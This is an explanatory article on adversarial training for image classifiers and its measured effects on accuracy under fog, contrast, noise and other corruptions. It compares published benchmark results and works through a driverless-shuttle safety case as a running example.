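# Adversarial training and robustness to natural corruptions and distribution shift

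## Adversarial training, image corruptions and operating conditions

Adversarial training is a method of training a machine-learning model, most often an image classifier, on inputs that an algorithm has altered to make the model fail. Developers use it because a change too small for a person to notice can make an image model assign a picture to the wrong class. Training on altered pictures makes such errors less likely. It also changes how well the model handles unaltered pictures, such as those taken in fog, in poor light or in an unfamiliar city. This side effect matters to anyone who has to vouch for a system's safety.

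Suppose a company runs a driverless shuttle that uses an image model to recognise pedestrians. Based on test drives, the company has claimed that the shuttle works in light fog. Its security team then finds that tiny changes to the camera image can stop the model from detecting a pedestrian, so the engineers retrain the model adversarially. The new model has the same structure and task as the old one but different weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and nobody has driven the shuttle in fog with it. Does the claim about light fog still hold?

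California regulators have restricted the weather in which driverless taxis can operate. The California DMV (2021), the state's motor vehicle department, allowed Cruise and Waymo to run paid driverless services in light fog. The California Public Utilities Commission, which also had to approve the services, did not authorise either company to operate in heavy fog or heavy rain.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

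An image model takes in a picture as a list of numbers. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of them, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. Each number ranges from 0 to 255, or from 0 to 1 after dividing by 255. An adversarial example is a picture x plus a small change δ, chosen so that the model gets x + δ wrong.

The change to a picture must be limited, since an attacker could otherwise replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of attack-resistant models, defines the limit as a set of permitted changes. An attack on a picture x succeeds if the change δ belongs to the set and the model's highest-scoring class for x + δ is not the true one. Researchers typically choose the set so that no change in it alters the picture's true label.

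Most work measures the size of a change with either the ℓ∞ or the ℓ2 norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest size the attack may reach in the stated norm. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32 pictures in ten classes, Croce and colleagues use the usual budgets of 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, they use an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

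These budgets allow different changes, so a value of ε is uninformative without its norm. With 8/255 in ℓ∞, an attacker can change each of the 3,072 values by at most 8 levels. With 0.5 in ℓ2, the attacker can change one value by half its range, or all of them by a little over 2 levels each.

### The training objective and one training step

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss low, where the loss is a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label. The result is a standard model. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attack inside the objective:

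min over θ of the average, over pictures x with labels y, of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the weights, L is the loss and S is the set of changes within the budget. The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the permitted change to each picture that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is the training, which finds weights that keep this worst-case loss low.

Solving the inner problem exactly is infeasible for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate the solution with projected gradient descent (PGD), which increases the loss by descending on its negative. For CIFAR-10, they use an ℓ∞ budget of 8 and seven steps of size 2, both on the 0–255 pixel scale. One training step runs as follows.

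1. Take a batch of training pictures and shift every pixel value by a random amount between −8 and 8.
2. Run the shifted pictures through the model and compute the loss. Then compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel value, keeping the weights fixed. The sign of the gradient gives the direction in which a small change to that value raises the loss.
3. Move every pixel value 2 levels in that direction.
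4. Project the result back into the permitted set: return any value that is now more than 8 levels from its original to the 8-level limit, and keep every value between 0 and 255.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the pictures have had seven moves.
6. Hold the altered pictures fixed, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and adjust the weights so that the loss on these pictures, with their original labels, goes down.

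If the random shift moves a pixel value from 120 to 125 and the gradient is positive, the first step raises it to 127. The second step would raise it to 129, but the projection brings it back to 128, where it stays unless the gradient changes sign.

In symbols, with x′ for the current altered picture, α for the size of a move and Π for the projection, steps 2 to 4 are

x′ ← Π [ x′ + α · sign(∇L(θ, x′, y)) ]

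where the gradient ∇ is with respect to the picture. For an ℓ2 budget, as Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, explain, one replaces the sign with the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length. Pixel values with more influence on the loss then move further, whereas the sign rule moves all of them equally. The ℓ2 projection shrinks the whole change whenever its length exceeds ε.

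A faster version of adversarial training uses the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of size ε. Kireev and colleagues say it needs about twice the computation of ordinary training. Taking seven steps and then updating the weights needs roughly eight times the computation of ordinary training. But training with FGSM risks what they call catastrophic overfitting, in which the model learns to withstand the single-step attack but not stronger ones.

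Step 6 treats the altered pictures as if they were ordinary data. Danskin's theorem shows that this lowers the worst-case loss, provided that the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues concede that neither condition holds for their networks, but they justify the method with experiments in which the adversarial loss falls steadily during training.

### What the training promises

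If the loss on a picture is low for every change in S, no attack limited to those changes can succeed on that picture. Mądry and colleagues aim for this guarantee, which is strong within the limits of S because it covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

Adversarial training minimizes an average loss, so a model can do well on this objective and still leave some pictures open to attack. Projected gradient descent (PGD) also finds a harmful change with no guarantee that it is the worst one. Testers face the same difficulty when they measure robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that a model classifies correctly under every permitted change. Croce and colleagues note that computing this share exactly is intractable in general. Testers therefore run the strongest attacks they have and count the pictures that the model still classifies correctly, which gives an upper bound that a better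 attack may lower.

Adversarial training gives no guarantee against changes outside its budget, and fog is outside it. A haze that brightens the dark parts of a picture by 40 levels changes them by five times an ℓ∞ budget of 8. Random noise can also exceed the budget. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, calculate that Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on the 0–1 scale moves a CIFAR-10 picture about 5.5 in ℓ2, which is eleven times the usual budget. The permitted set includes the unaltered picture, since δ may be zero, so the training objective accounts to some extent for accuracy in clear conditions, but it has no term for the foggy picture. Croce and colleagues accordingly describe resistance to small changes within such a budget as necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

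Adversarial training still affects performance in fog or noise, because changing the weights also changes the model's behaviour outside the perturbation budget. Performance may improve or worsen depending on the corruption, and only measurement can show which.

### Simulated corruptions and natural shifts

Robustness to corruptions is usually measured on ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced both datasets in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, using software to degrade existing test images in 15 ways, which fall into four groups. They call these degradations common corruptions because they occur in camera images without an attacker.

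| Group | Corruptions | What they imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Low light, the discrete nature of light, bit errors |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Poor focus, textured glass, a fast-moving camera, a camera rushing towards an object |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Falling snow, ice on a lens or window, fog, changes in daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic, pixelation, JPEG | Lighting and object colour, local stretching, enlargement of a low-resolution picture, lossy compression |

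Each corruption has five severity levels, from barely visible to severe, which makes 75 degraded versions of the test set. The programs add variation where possible. For fog, they use the diamond-square algorithm, which generates random cloud-like textures, to give each image a different pattern.

Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the 15 test corruptions, since a model trained on them would look more robust than it is. They provide four others for tuning (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation). An earlier version of the paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), also warned that corruption tests on 32-by-32 images do not predict robustness on larger ones. This matters because much adversarial training research uses CIFAR-10, whose images are that size.

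Corruption accuracy is the share of corrupted pictures that a model classifies correctly, averaged over corruptions and severities. With all 15 corruptions at all five severities, it is the average of 75 accuracies. Hendrycks and Dietterich report mean corruption error (mCE), for which lower is better. For each corruption, they add up the model's error rates at the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network that serves as the baseline. They then average the 15 ratios. Dividing by AlexNet's errors compensates for some corruptions being harder than others. Fog, for instance, often hides an object more than a change of brightness does.

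Either way, the overall figure is an average, and fog contributes one fifteenth of it. If a model's accuracy in fog fell by 15 percentage points and nothing else changed, its corruption accuracy would fall by only one point, so the shuttle company would have to look at the fog figure separately.

A simulated corruption applies a known change to an existing test image. A natural dataset shift is a difference between training and test images that arises from how people collected real, unmodified images, such as a different year, camera, country or way of choosing what to photograph. Nobody can write down the function that turns one collection into the other, and several things usually change together. A photograph of a foggy road differs from one of a clear road in traffic, headlights and road surface as well as in haze. A model's score on synthetic fog therefore can't be taken as evidence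 of its performance on real foggy roads without further argument.

### Operating conditions and the safety case

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of road, weather and light conditions a system is designed to handle. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs approval of automated driving systems in the EU, legally defines the term to include environmental, geographical and time-of-day limits. UN News, in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), reported that a UN forum had approved the first worldwide regulations for such systems. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary of the draft by the law firm Sidley, lists weather and lighting among the conditions a manufacturer must describe. The shuttle's domain includes light fog but not heavy fog.

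A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The practice grew out of industrial disasters, and *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) cites the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988 as examples. For machine-learning components, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a process for building the argument and gathering its evidence alongside development. The process is demanding. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies it to a pedestrian emergency-braking component and counts 34 separate pieces of evidence.

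A safety claim is a statement in a safety case that the system meets a safety requirement under stated conditions. It must be specific enough to be true or false, which "The shuttle is robust" hardly is. Test drives can support a more specific claim, such as "In fog with visibility of at least 200 metres, the model misses fewer than one pedestrian in 10,000 within braking distance." After the retraining, the company can leave this claim unchanged in its safety case, but the test drives supporting it used the old model.

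### Two meanings of "robust"

When security engineers call a model robust, they mean robust against an adversary. They specify what the adversary may do, here any change within the budget, and count a single successful attack as a failure of the model, no matter how unlikely that exact image is to arise by chance.

A safety engineer considers the conditions a system will meet and how often it will fail in them. These failures need not involve an adversary or a broken part. The European Commission's regulation uses the term "operational safety" for this concern, and its definition expressly covers missed detections and disturbances such as fog, rain and shadows when the system has no fault.

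Ford and colleagues define both kinds of robustness in terms of a model's error set, which contains all the inputs it gets wrong. Adversarial robustness is the probability that a random clean picture lies further than ε from the nearest point of that set. Corruption robustness is the probability that a random corrupted picture falls outside the set. The first depends on how far the errors are from clean pictures, and the second on how much of the region of corrupted pictures they fill. A model may therefore have no errors close to its clean pictures but many among its foggy ones.

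Using "robustness" for both adversarial attacks and natural corruptions causes trouble. Hendrycks and Dietterich observed that research papers often used the word to mean only adversarial robustness. Safety guidance uses it too. According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), the safety requirements in AMLAS always rest on a model's performance and robustness. So the shuttle's security team can correctly report that the retrained model is more robust, and a colleague can then file that report where the safety case needs evidence about fog.

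## Measured gains and losses for each type of corruption

Ford and colleagues tested three CIFAR-10 classifiers on simulated corruptions: a standard model, a model they trained on images with random Gaussian noise added, and the adversarially trained network that Mądry and colleagues had released. The corrupted images were uncompressed, which affects the results.

Across 15 corruptions at five severities, the adversarially trained model had an accuracy of 80.9%, compared with 76.3% for the standard model. Under the most severe contrast corruption, however, its accuracy was 55.3%, compared with 85.7% for the standard model. It also did worse than the standard model under fog.

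| Accuracy (%) at severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast, standard | 94.7 | 94.2 | 93.7 | 92.5 | 85.7 |
| Contrast, adversarially trained | 86.7 | 84.6 | 82.1 | 76.4 | 55.3 |
| Fog, standard | 94.9 | 94.8 | 94.0 | 91.7 | 76.6 |
| Fog, adversarially trained | 86.8 | 84.7 | 79.2 | 68.4 | 44.2 |

The gap in fog grows from 8 points at the mildest setting to 32 at the most severe. Even 8 points is a lot, since it means the share of wrong answers rises from about 5% to 13%. The shuttle company can't tell from the benchmark which column corresponds to its light fog, because the severity levels are settings in a program and aren't matched to visibility in metres.

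Training on random noise reduced accuracy on the contrast corruption even more than adversarial training did. With noise of standard deviation up to 0.1, accuracy at the most severe contrast setting was 19.4%, and average accuracy in fog was 71.5%, slightly below the adversarially trained model's 72.7%. These losses can therefore occur without adversarial training. The noise-trained model was more accurate than the adversarially trained model on noise (91.8% against 82.8% on shot noise) but less accurate on blur (71.6% against 80.5% on motion blur).

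### All fifteen corruptions on CIFAR-10-C

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar comparison with a different standard model. The figures below are averages over the five severity levels, and the changes are calculated from the unrounded accuracies.

| Condition | Standard (%) | Adversarially trained (%) | Change (points) |
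|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 96.3 | 87.3 | −9.0 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 68.8 | +14.5 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 82.8 | +15.0 |
| Speckle noise | 70.4 | 81.8 | +11.4 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.2 | +23.4 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7 | 82.1 | +9.4 |
| Zoom blur | 80.5 | 82.8 | +2.3 |
| Motion blur | 80.8 | 80.5 | −0.3 |
| Defocus blur | 84.6 | 83.6 | −1.0 |
| Snow | 85.1 | 82.6 | −2.5 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 72.6 | −17.3 |
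| Brightness | 94.9 | 87.1 | −7.9 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 77.0 | −5.3 |
| Elastic | 86.0 | 81.8 | −4.3 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 85.3 | +12.1 |
| JPEG | 80.1 | 85.4 | +5.3 |
| Average of the 15 corruptions | 77.3 | 81.0 | +3.7 |

Eight corruptions gain and seven lose. The average rises, although mCE, with the standard model as the baseline, gets worse, from 100 to 108.

The adversarially trained model's accuracy varies much less across corruptions. Twelve of its 15 corruption accuracies lie between 80% and 88%, while the standard model's range from 54% to 95%. Part of the reason is that adversarial training lowers this network's accuracy on clean pictures by 9 points, which leaves little room to beat a standard model that is already accurate on a corruption. Adversarial training raises accuracy on every corruption where the standard model scores below 80.5% and lowers it on every one where the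 standard model scores higher.

Measuring each model's drop from its own clean accuracy separates the effect of a corruption from a general loss of accuracy. Brightness lowers the standard model's accuracy by 1.3 points and the adversarially trained model's by 0.2, so the latter's loss on brightness reflects its lower clean accuracy. Fog lowers the standard model's accuracy by 6.3 points and the adversarially trained model's by 14.6, and it is the only corruption in the table that causes a larger drop in the adversarially trained model. For the shuttle, absolute accuracy still matters most, since missing a pedestrian is just as dangerous whatever the cause. But an engineer looking for a remedy would want to know whether the model has become worse at fog or worse at everything.

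### Why figures from different papers do not compare

The accuracies that the two papers report for adversarial training agree to within 0.1 points on every corruption. They almost certainly come from the same network, so the second set of results does not independently confirm the first.

The adversarially trained model appears to be the same in both papers, but the standard models differ. Both papers give the architecture as Wide-ResNet-28-10, yet the standard model scores 92.2% on contrast in Ford and colleagues and 82.3% in Yin and colleagues. Adversarial training therefore lowers accuracy on contrast by 15 points in the first paper and 5 in the second. On fog the two standard models nearly agree, at 90.4% and 90.0%, so the measured loss is more reliable. Comparisons between different architectures are even less reliable than the contrast comparison.

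Both papers report results for 15 corruptions, but their list differs from the benchmark's standard 15. They replace Gaussian noise and frost with speckle noise and Gaussian blur, which Hendrycks and Dietterich set aside for tuning.

File compression is the least obvious problem. Hendrycks and Dietterich released ImageNet-C as JPEG files, and JPEG compression adds faint artefacts on top of each corruption. Generating the corrupted images in memory and feeding them straight to the model avoids these artefacts. Ford and colleagues tested both versions, which a person can hardly tell apart, on Inception v3, an image network they had trained with Gaussian noise. Under the most severe Gaussian noise, the network classified 57% of the images correctly when they were generated in memory and 10% when they came from the released files.

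Compression can reverse a comparison between training methods. In the mildest fog, training Inception v3 on noise lowered its accuracy from 67.3% to 65.1% on images corrupted in memory but raised it from 61.3% to 62.9% on the compressed files. In the most severe fog, noise training lowered accuracy by 11 points in memory and by under 3 on the files. The size of the effect could be different for adversarial training. Still, a fog result from ImageNet-C is hard to interpret unless readers know which version of the images the researchers used. The CIFAR-10-C files do not have this problem, because their format adds no compression.

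### Larger photographs

In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) tested existing adversarially trained models on ImageNet-C and did not find the gain in average accuracy seen on CIFAR-10-C. They compared two of these models with standard networks of the same family, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152. They used the compressed ImageNet-C files, as the benchmark's creators advise.

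| Accuracy (%) | ResNet-50, standard | ResNet-50, adversarially trained | ResNet-152, standard | ResNet-152, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 29.3 | 20.5 | 35.7 | 35.2 |
| Shot noise | 27.0 | 19.1 | 34.3 | 34.4 |
| Impulse noise | 23.8 | 12.4 | 29.6 | 24.8 |
| Defocus blur | 38.7 | 21.4 | 45.1 | 22.1 |
| Glass blur | 26.8 | 30.8 | 32.8 | 31.7 |
| Motion blur | 38.7 | 30.4 | 48.4 | 30.9 |
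| Zoom blur | 36.2 | 31.4 | 40.5 | 32.0 |
| Snow | 32.5 | 24.4 | 38.7 | 42.0 |
| Frost | 38.1 | 25.6 | 43.9 | 40.4 |
| Fog | 45.8 | 5.8 | 49.1 | 4.6 |
| Brightness | 68.0 | 51.1 | 71.2 | 58.8 |
| Contrast | 39.1 | 7.8 | 42.8 | 9.3 |
| Elastic | 45.2 | 45.4 | 51.1 | 47.2 |
| Pixelation | 44.8 | 53.4 | 50.5 | 54.1 |
| JPEG | 53.4 | 56.3 | 60.5 | 58.0 |
| Average | 39.2 | 29.1 | 45.0 | 35.0 |

Both adversarially trained networks lose about 10 points of accuracy on average compared with the standard ones, and fog and contrast account for roughly half of that loss. In fog, the adversarially trained networks classify about one picture in 20 correctly, while the standard ones classify nearly half correctly. Pixelation is the only corruption on which both adversarially trained networks clearly improve.

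The noise result seems to contradict the CIFAR-10 figures, partly because adversarial training lowered ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 75.2% to 60.5%. Gaussian noise lowers accuracy by about 46 points for the standard network and 40 for the adversarially trained one, so the adversarially trained network loses slightly less but is still less accurate on noisy images. On fog, it loses more points than the standard network and is also less accurate.

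I don't think these comparisons isolate the effect of adversarial training, partly because the adversarially trained ResNet-152 also has an extra denoising layer. Other groups trained both networks with their own recipes, and the perturbation budget alone can change the results considerably.

Rusak and colleagues also tested a version of AlexNet trained against universal perturbations, each a single change that fools a model when added to almost any picture. Its overall accuracy on corrupted images rose from 21.1% to 22.2%. Accuracy nearly doubled on Gaussian noise, from 11.4% to 20.1%, but fell on fog from 18.1% to 4.3%.

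Hendrycks and Dietterich had earlier reported that a related method, adversarial logit pairing, improved corruption robustness on a reduced version of ImageNet. Rusak and colleagues point out that later work found the method does not improve resistance to attacks. The earlier gain is therefore weak evidence about the effects of adversarial training that does improve it.

### Handwritten digits and the RobustBench collection

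Ford and colleagues tested the adversarially trained model that Mądry and colleagues released for MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Its accuracy was 78.2% in Gaussian noise, compared with 96.9% for a standard model, and 27.5% in pepper noise, compared with 81.4%. On MNIST-C, a set of corrupted digits, Rusak and colleagues found an average accuracy of 75.6% with adversarial training and 86.9% without it. Impulse noise and brightness accounted for most of the loss, while accuracy in fog rose from 50% to 63%.

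This is close to the reverse of the CIFAR-10 pattern. Ford and colleagues treat MNIST as a special case, because a network can resist small changes to a digit by learning a threshold that turns each pixel black or white. That shortcut doesn't work for colour photographs. MNIST results are a poor guide to how a network will perform on a road, but they show that a network can resist small attacks and still have poor accuracy in ordinary noise.

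RobustBench tested the models then in its public collection, 39 built to resist ℓ∞ attacks and 17 built to resist ℓ2 attacks, on the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C. These models tended to do significantly better than a standard one, especially those trained for ℓ2. Models with higher robust accuracy also tended to have higher accuracy on the corrupted images.

The maintainers note that higher robust accuracy often comes with higher accuracy on clean pictures, so some of the models behind that correlation may simply be better classifiers overall. Some also had extra training data. Because the analysis averages over corruptions, it doesn't show whether the better models still lost accuracy in fog. The correlation does make it less likely that the average gain on CIFAR-10-C is a quirk of one released network.

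### Large pretrained models

Image models have grown much larger since these experiments, and many now serve as the visual part of a system that also handles language. In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) tested such systems on captioning. In each system, an image encoder turns a photograph into numbers that a language model uses to write a caption.

They compared four encoders. The first was ordinary CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with text. The next two, FARE and Sim-CLIP, are versions of CLIP that their developers adversarially fine-tuned briefly, with only two passes through the data for FARE. The fourth was ViT-G, a large vision transformer (a network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches). Its developers trained it adversarially from the start, first on billions of examples from the web and then on ImageNet.

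The researchers corrupted the photographs and measured the percentage drop in each system's caption score from the mildest setting to the most severe. The score reflects agreement with captions that people wrote, so a smaller drop is better.

| Fall in caption score (%) | CLIP | FARE | Sim-CLIP | ViT-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 31.2 | 94.0 | 95.7 | 95.7 |
| Fog | 14.5 | 84.3 | 82.0 | 56.7 |
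| Snow | 13.6 | 50.2 | 47.7 | 25.4 |
| Brightness | 3.9 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 7.2 |
| Defocus blur | 26.6 | 61.4 | 59.7 | 45.9 |
| Motion blur | 21.6 | 61.4 | 58.7 | 39.6 |
| Glass blur | 58.9 | 70.1 | 69.9 | 48.6 |
| Gaussian noise | 33.9 | 55.7 | 49.1 | 27.9 |
| Pixelation | 7.6 | 14.2 | 13.0 | 8.7 |
| Elastic | 33.6 | 32.6 | 31.2 | 25.4 |
| JPEG | 10.7 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 2.2 |

The short fine-tuning worsened results under almost every corruption, including noise. Malik and colleagues suggest that it damages the general abilities CLIP gained in its original training. Large-scale adversarial training did better on nearly every corruption, and in Gaussian noise its drop in score was smaller than ordinary CLIP's. It made no difference for contrast, where a caption score of 100 under the mildest corruption would drop under the most severe to about 6 with FARE and about 4 with Sim-CLIP or ViT-G. In fog,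 ViT-G's drop was still about four times CLIP's.

These percentages are not accuracies, and they don't show each system's starting score. On clean photographs, the CLIP system scored 126.5 and the ViT-G system 110.4. If both had started from those scores, they would have ended at about 84 and 80 in severe Gaussian noise, with CLIP still ahead despite its larger fall. The improvement over the fine-tuned encoders also can't be credited to the scale of adversarial training alone. ViT-G had different training data from CLIP, and Malik and colleagues trained the language side of its system to work with it, whereas FARE and Sim-CLIP are drop-in replacements for CLIP.

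*LAION-C* (2025), which proposes a replacement benchmark, reports that most ImageNet-C corruptions are no longer unfamiliar to models trained on web images, because those images already include blur and compression artefacts. A small drop in CLIP's accuracy may therefore reflect exposure to similar corruptions during training, and might not hold for conditions that are rare online. The loss on contrast and fog after adversarial training is real either way, but CLIP's strong initial results may overstate its robustness.

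### Medical images

Adversarial training did much better in a recent test on medical images. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) trained networks on five collections of 32-by-32 images, covering tissue slides, chest X-rays, retinal scans, abdominal CT and breast ultrasound. They used an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that adds a penalty to the ordinary loss for any change in the model's predictions when an attack alters the image. They tested the networks on MedMNIST-C, which applies corruptions such as noise, blur, contrast changes and JPEG compression to the test images.

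Average accuracy on corrupted pictures rose on four of the five collections, all but the chest X-rays (PneumoniaMNIST). It rose from 24.9% to 45.8% on the tissue slides (PathMNIST) and from 27.7% to 60.9% on the retinal scans (OctMNIST). These are balanced accuracies, which weight every class equally, regardless of how many pictures it has.

Accuracy on clean images fell from 88.6% to 76.1% on the tissue slides and from 82.9% to 72.6% on the retinal scans. That loss might be worth accepting for a hospital whose scanners vary in quality, but probably not for one with a single well-kept scanner.

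The gains are large, and Mouton and colleagues tuned the standard models carefully, trying 32 combinations of settings for each collection. However, the study does not report results for each corruption separately. MedMNIST-C includes contrast changes, and an average gain of 33 points on the retinal scans could easily include a loss on contrast. The researchers acknowledge that they used only small pictures and artificial corruptions. They also did not train the standard models on pictures altered in ordinary ways, though doing so might have narrowed the gap.

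### Which conditions gain, lose and vary

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on fog and contrast in every comparison above that reports them separately, except for fog on handwritten digits. This is the best-supported finding in the set, since the losses occur with small and large images and in both older networks and a large vision transformer. They are also usually the largest losses in the table. Accuracy on brightness corruption falls in every comparison too, though on CIFAR-10 the drop in clean accuracy accounts for all of the loss. Accuracy on defocus and motion blur falls in every photograph comparison, by two points or less on CIFAR-10 and by 8 to 23 points on the two ResNets.

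Adversarial training does not improve accuracy on any type of corruption in every test. Pixelation comes close, with higher accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on all three ImageNet networks, but it hurt the adversarially trained captioning systems slightly more than ordinary CLIP. With JPEG compression, accuracy rose in every photograph test except the one on ResNet-152. With glass blur, accuracy rose more often than it fell, and the 23-point rise on CIFAR-10 was the largest there for any corruption.

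Adversarial training helps with noise less reliably than its reputation suggests. Robustness to noise improves clearly on CIFAR-10 and for the AlexNet trained against universal perturbations, but worsens for ResNet-50 and the briefly fine-tuned CLIP encoders. For ResNet-152 it hardly changes, except that robustness to impulse noise worsens. Results for snow, frost, zoom blur and elastic distortion also change direction from one model to another. The shuttle company would have to test its own retrained model on any of these corruptions.

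## Why noise improves while fog and contrast get worse

A geometric explanation for the gain on noise fits most of the measurements. The loss on fog and contrast is harder to explain. The leading explanation is based on the scale of the patterns that a corruption changes. It fits much of the evidence, but several experiments contradict it.

### Distance to the nearest error

Ford and colleagues start with a linear model, which separates two classes with a flat boundary. Every picture on the far side of the boundary is misclassified. Let d be the ℓ2 distance from a clean picture to the boundary. Gaussian noise adds a separate random number, with standard deviation σ, to each of the picture's n values.

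Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can cause an error, because a sideways move never crosses a flat surface. That part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the picture has. The model gets the noisy picture wrong when this number exceeds d, so its error rate μ is

μ = Φ(−d/σ), which rearranges to d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, so Φ⁻¹(μ) is negative when μ is below one half.

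If a model makes 1% errors at σ = 0.1, with pixel values between 0 and 1, the nearest error lies at a distance of 0.23, because Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. A typical noisy picture lies much further away, at σ√n, which is 5.54 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture. An attacker who knows the right direction can cause an error with a change less than one twentieth the size of the noise. If a picture had only three values, the typical noise would have a length of 0.17 and the attacker would have no such advantage.

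The same formula shows why pushing the boundary away helps with noise. If training moves the boundary from a distance of 0.23 to 0.35, the error rate at σ = 0.1 falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 4,300. At a distance of 0.5, the usual ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10, it falls below 1 in 3 million.

The formula assumes a flat boundary, which real networks do not have, so Ford and colleagues checked how closely real networks follow it. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate, then used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. Most results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet lay close to the linear prediction. Adversarial training and training on noise each increased both the distance to the nearest error and the noise level the network tolerated, but adversarial training increased the distance more, while noise training increased the tolerated noise more.

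The formula is only a rough guide for a single picture. At σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The formula predicts that the nearest "miniature poodle" error is at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that class found one at 0.189. But an attack that could aim for any wrong class found an error at 0.024. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network departed furthest from the formula, with errors further away than its performance in noise would suggest.

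The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a firmer result without assuming a flat boundary. If a model's error rate μ in Gaussian noise is below one half, the median distance from a noisy picture to the nearest error is at most −σ Φ⁻¹(μ). Increasing that distance beyond this bound requires making errors in noise rarer. The theorem does not cover distances from clean pictures, so it is consistent with the handwritten-digit model that resisted small attacks but still did badly in noise.

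Failed defences give some further support. Ford and colleagues tested several published methods that had appeared to resist attacks only because they disrupted the attacker's gradients, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise.

This doesn't guarantee that an adversarially trained model will be more accurate on noisy images than a standard model. If a model misclassifies a clean image, it will usually misclassify the noisy version too, and adversarial training can cause many new errors on clean images, as it did for ResNet-50.

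The argument also depends on the noise being random. Adding 0.1 to every value of a CIFAR-10 picture moves it a distance of 5.54, the same as typical noise with σ = 0.1. Noise spreads that change over thousands of directions, with only about 0.1 in any given one. Uniform brightening moves the picture the full 5.54 in a single direction, so it can cross a nearby boundary there even if the boundary is far away in other directions. Fog and contrast changes are also coordinated across many pixels, so their effect depends on which patterns the model uses.

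### Spatial frequency

Any picture is a sum of striped wave patterns of different widths, orientations and strengths. A pattern's spatial frequency is the number of times it repeats across the picture. Low frequencies are broad patterns, such as a bright sky above a dark road, and high frequencies are fine ones, such as the weave of a coat. The Fourier transform calculates the strength of each pattern.

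Ordinary photographs have most of their strength at low frequencies. Gaussian noise has equal strength at all of them, so compared with a photograph it is a high-frequency change. Blur mostly removes fine detail, which makes it a high-frequency change as well. Fog mainly adds broad patterns of brightness. Lowering the contrast pulls every pixel value towards the picture's average m, which gives

C(X) − X = −(1 − c)(X − m)

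where X is the picture, C(X) the corrupted version and c the fraction of contrast that remains. The change is thus a faded negative of the picture itself. It is a low-frequency change because photographs are mostly low-frequency.

Yin and colleagues measure this with the fraction of a corruption's energy at high frequency:

‖H(C(X) − X)‖² / ‖C(X) − X‖²

H is a high-pass filter, which removes broad patterns and keeps fine ones. The researchers average the fraction over test pictures and severities. Their CIFAR-10 filter keeps 729 of the 1,024 frequency components in each colour channel, so the fraction for Gaussian noise is about 0.71, ignoring the effect of clipping pixel values.

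"Low" and "high" frequency are relative terms here. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) replots the fog spectrum on a logarithmic scale, which shows high-frequency content that is hard to see on the ordinary scale. The cutoff between them is also a convention, and *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) sets it differently for the same 32-by-32 images.

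A Fourier heat map shows which frequencies a model is sensitive to. Let U(i,j) be a pure wave pattern with frequency i in one direction and j in the other, scaled to length 1. The tester adds it to each picture:

X′ = X + r · v · U(i,j)

Here v is the size of the change and r is randomly +1 or −1. The error rate on the altered pictures gives the colour of one point on the map. Repeating this for every pair (i,j) fills in the map, with the lowest frequencies at the centre.

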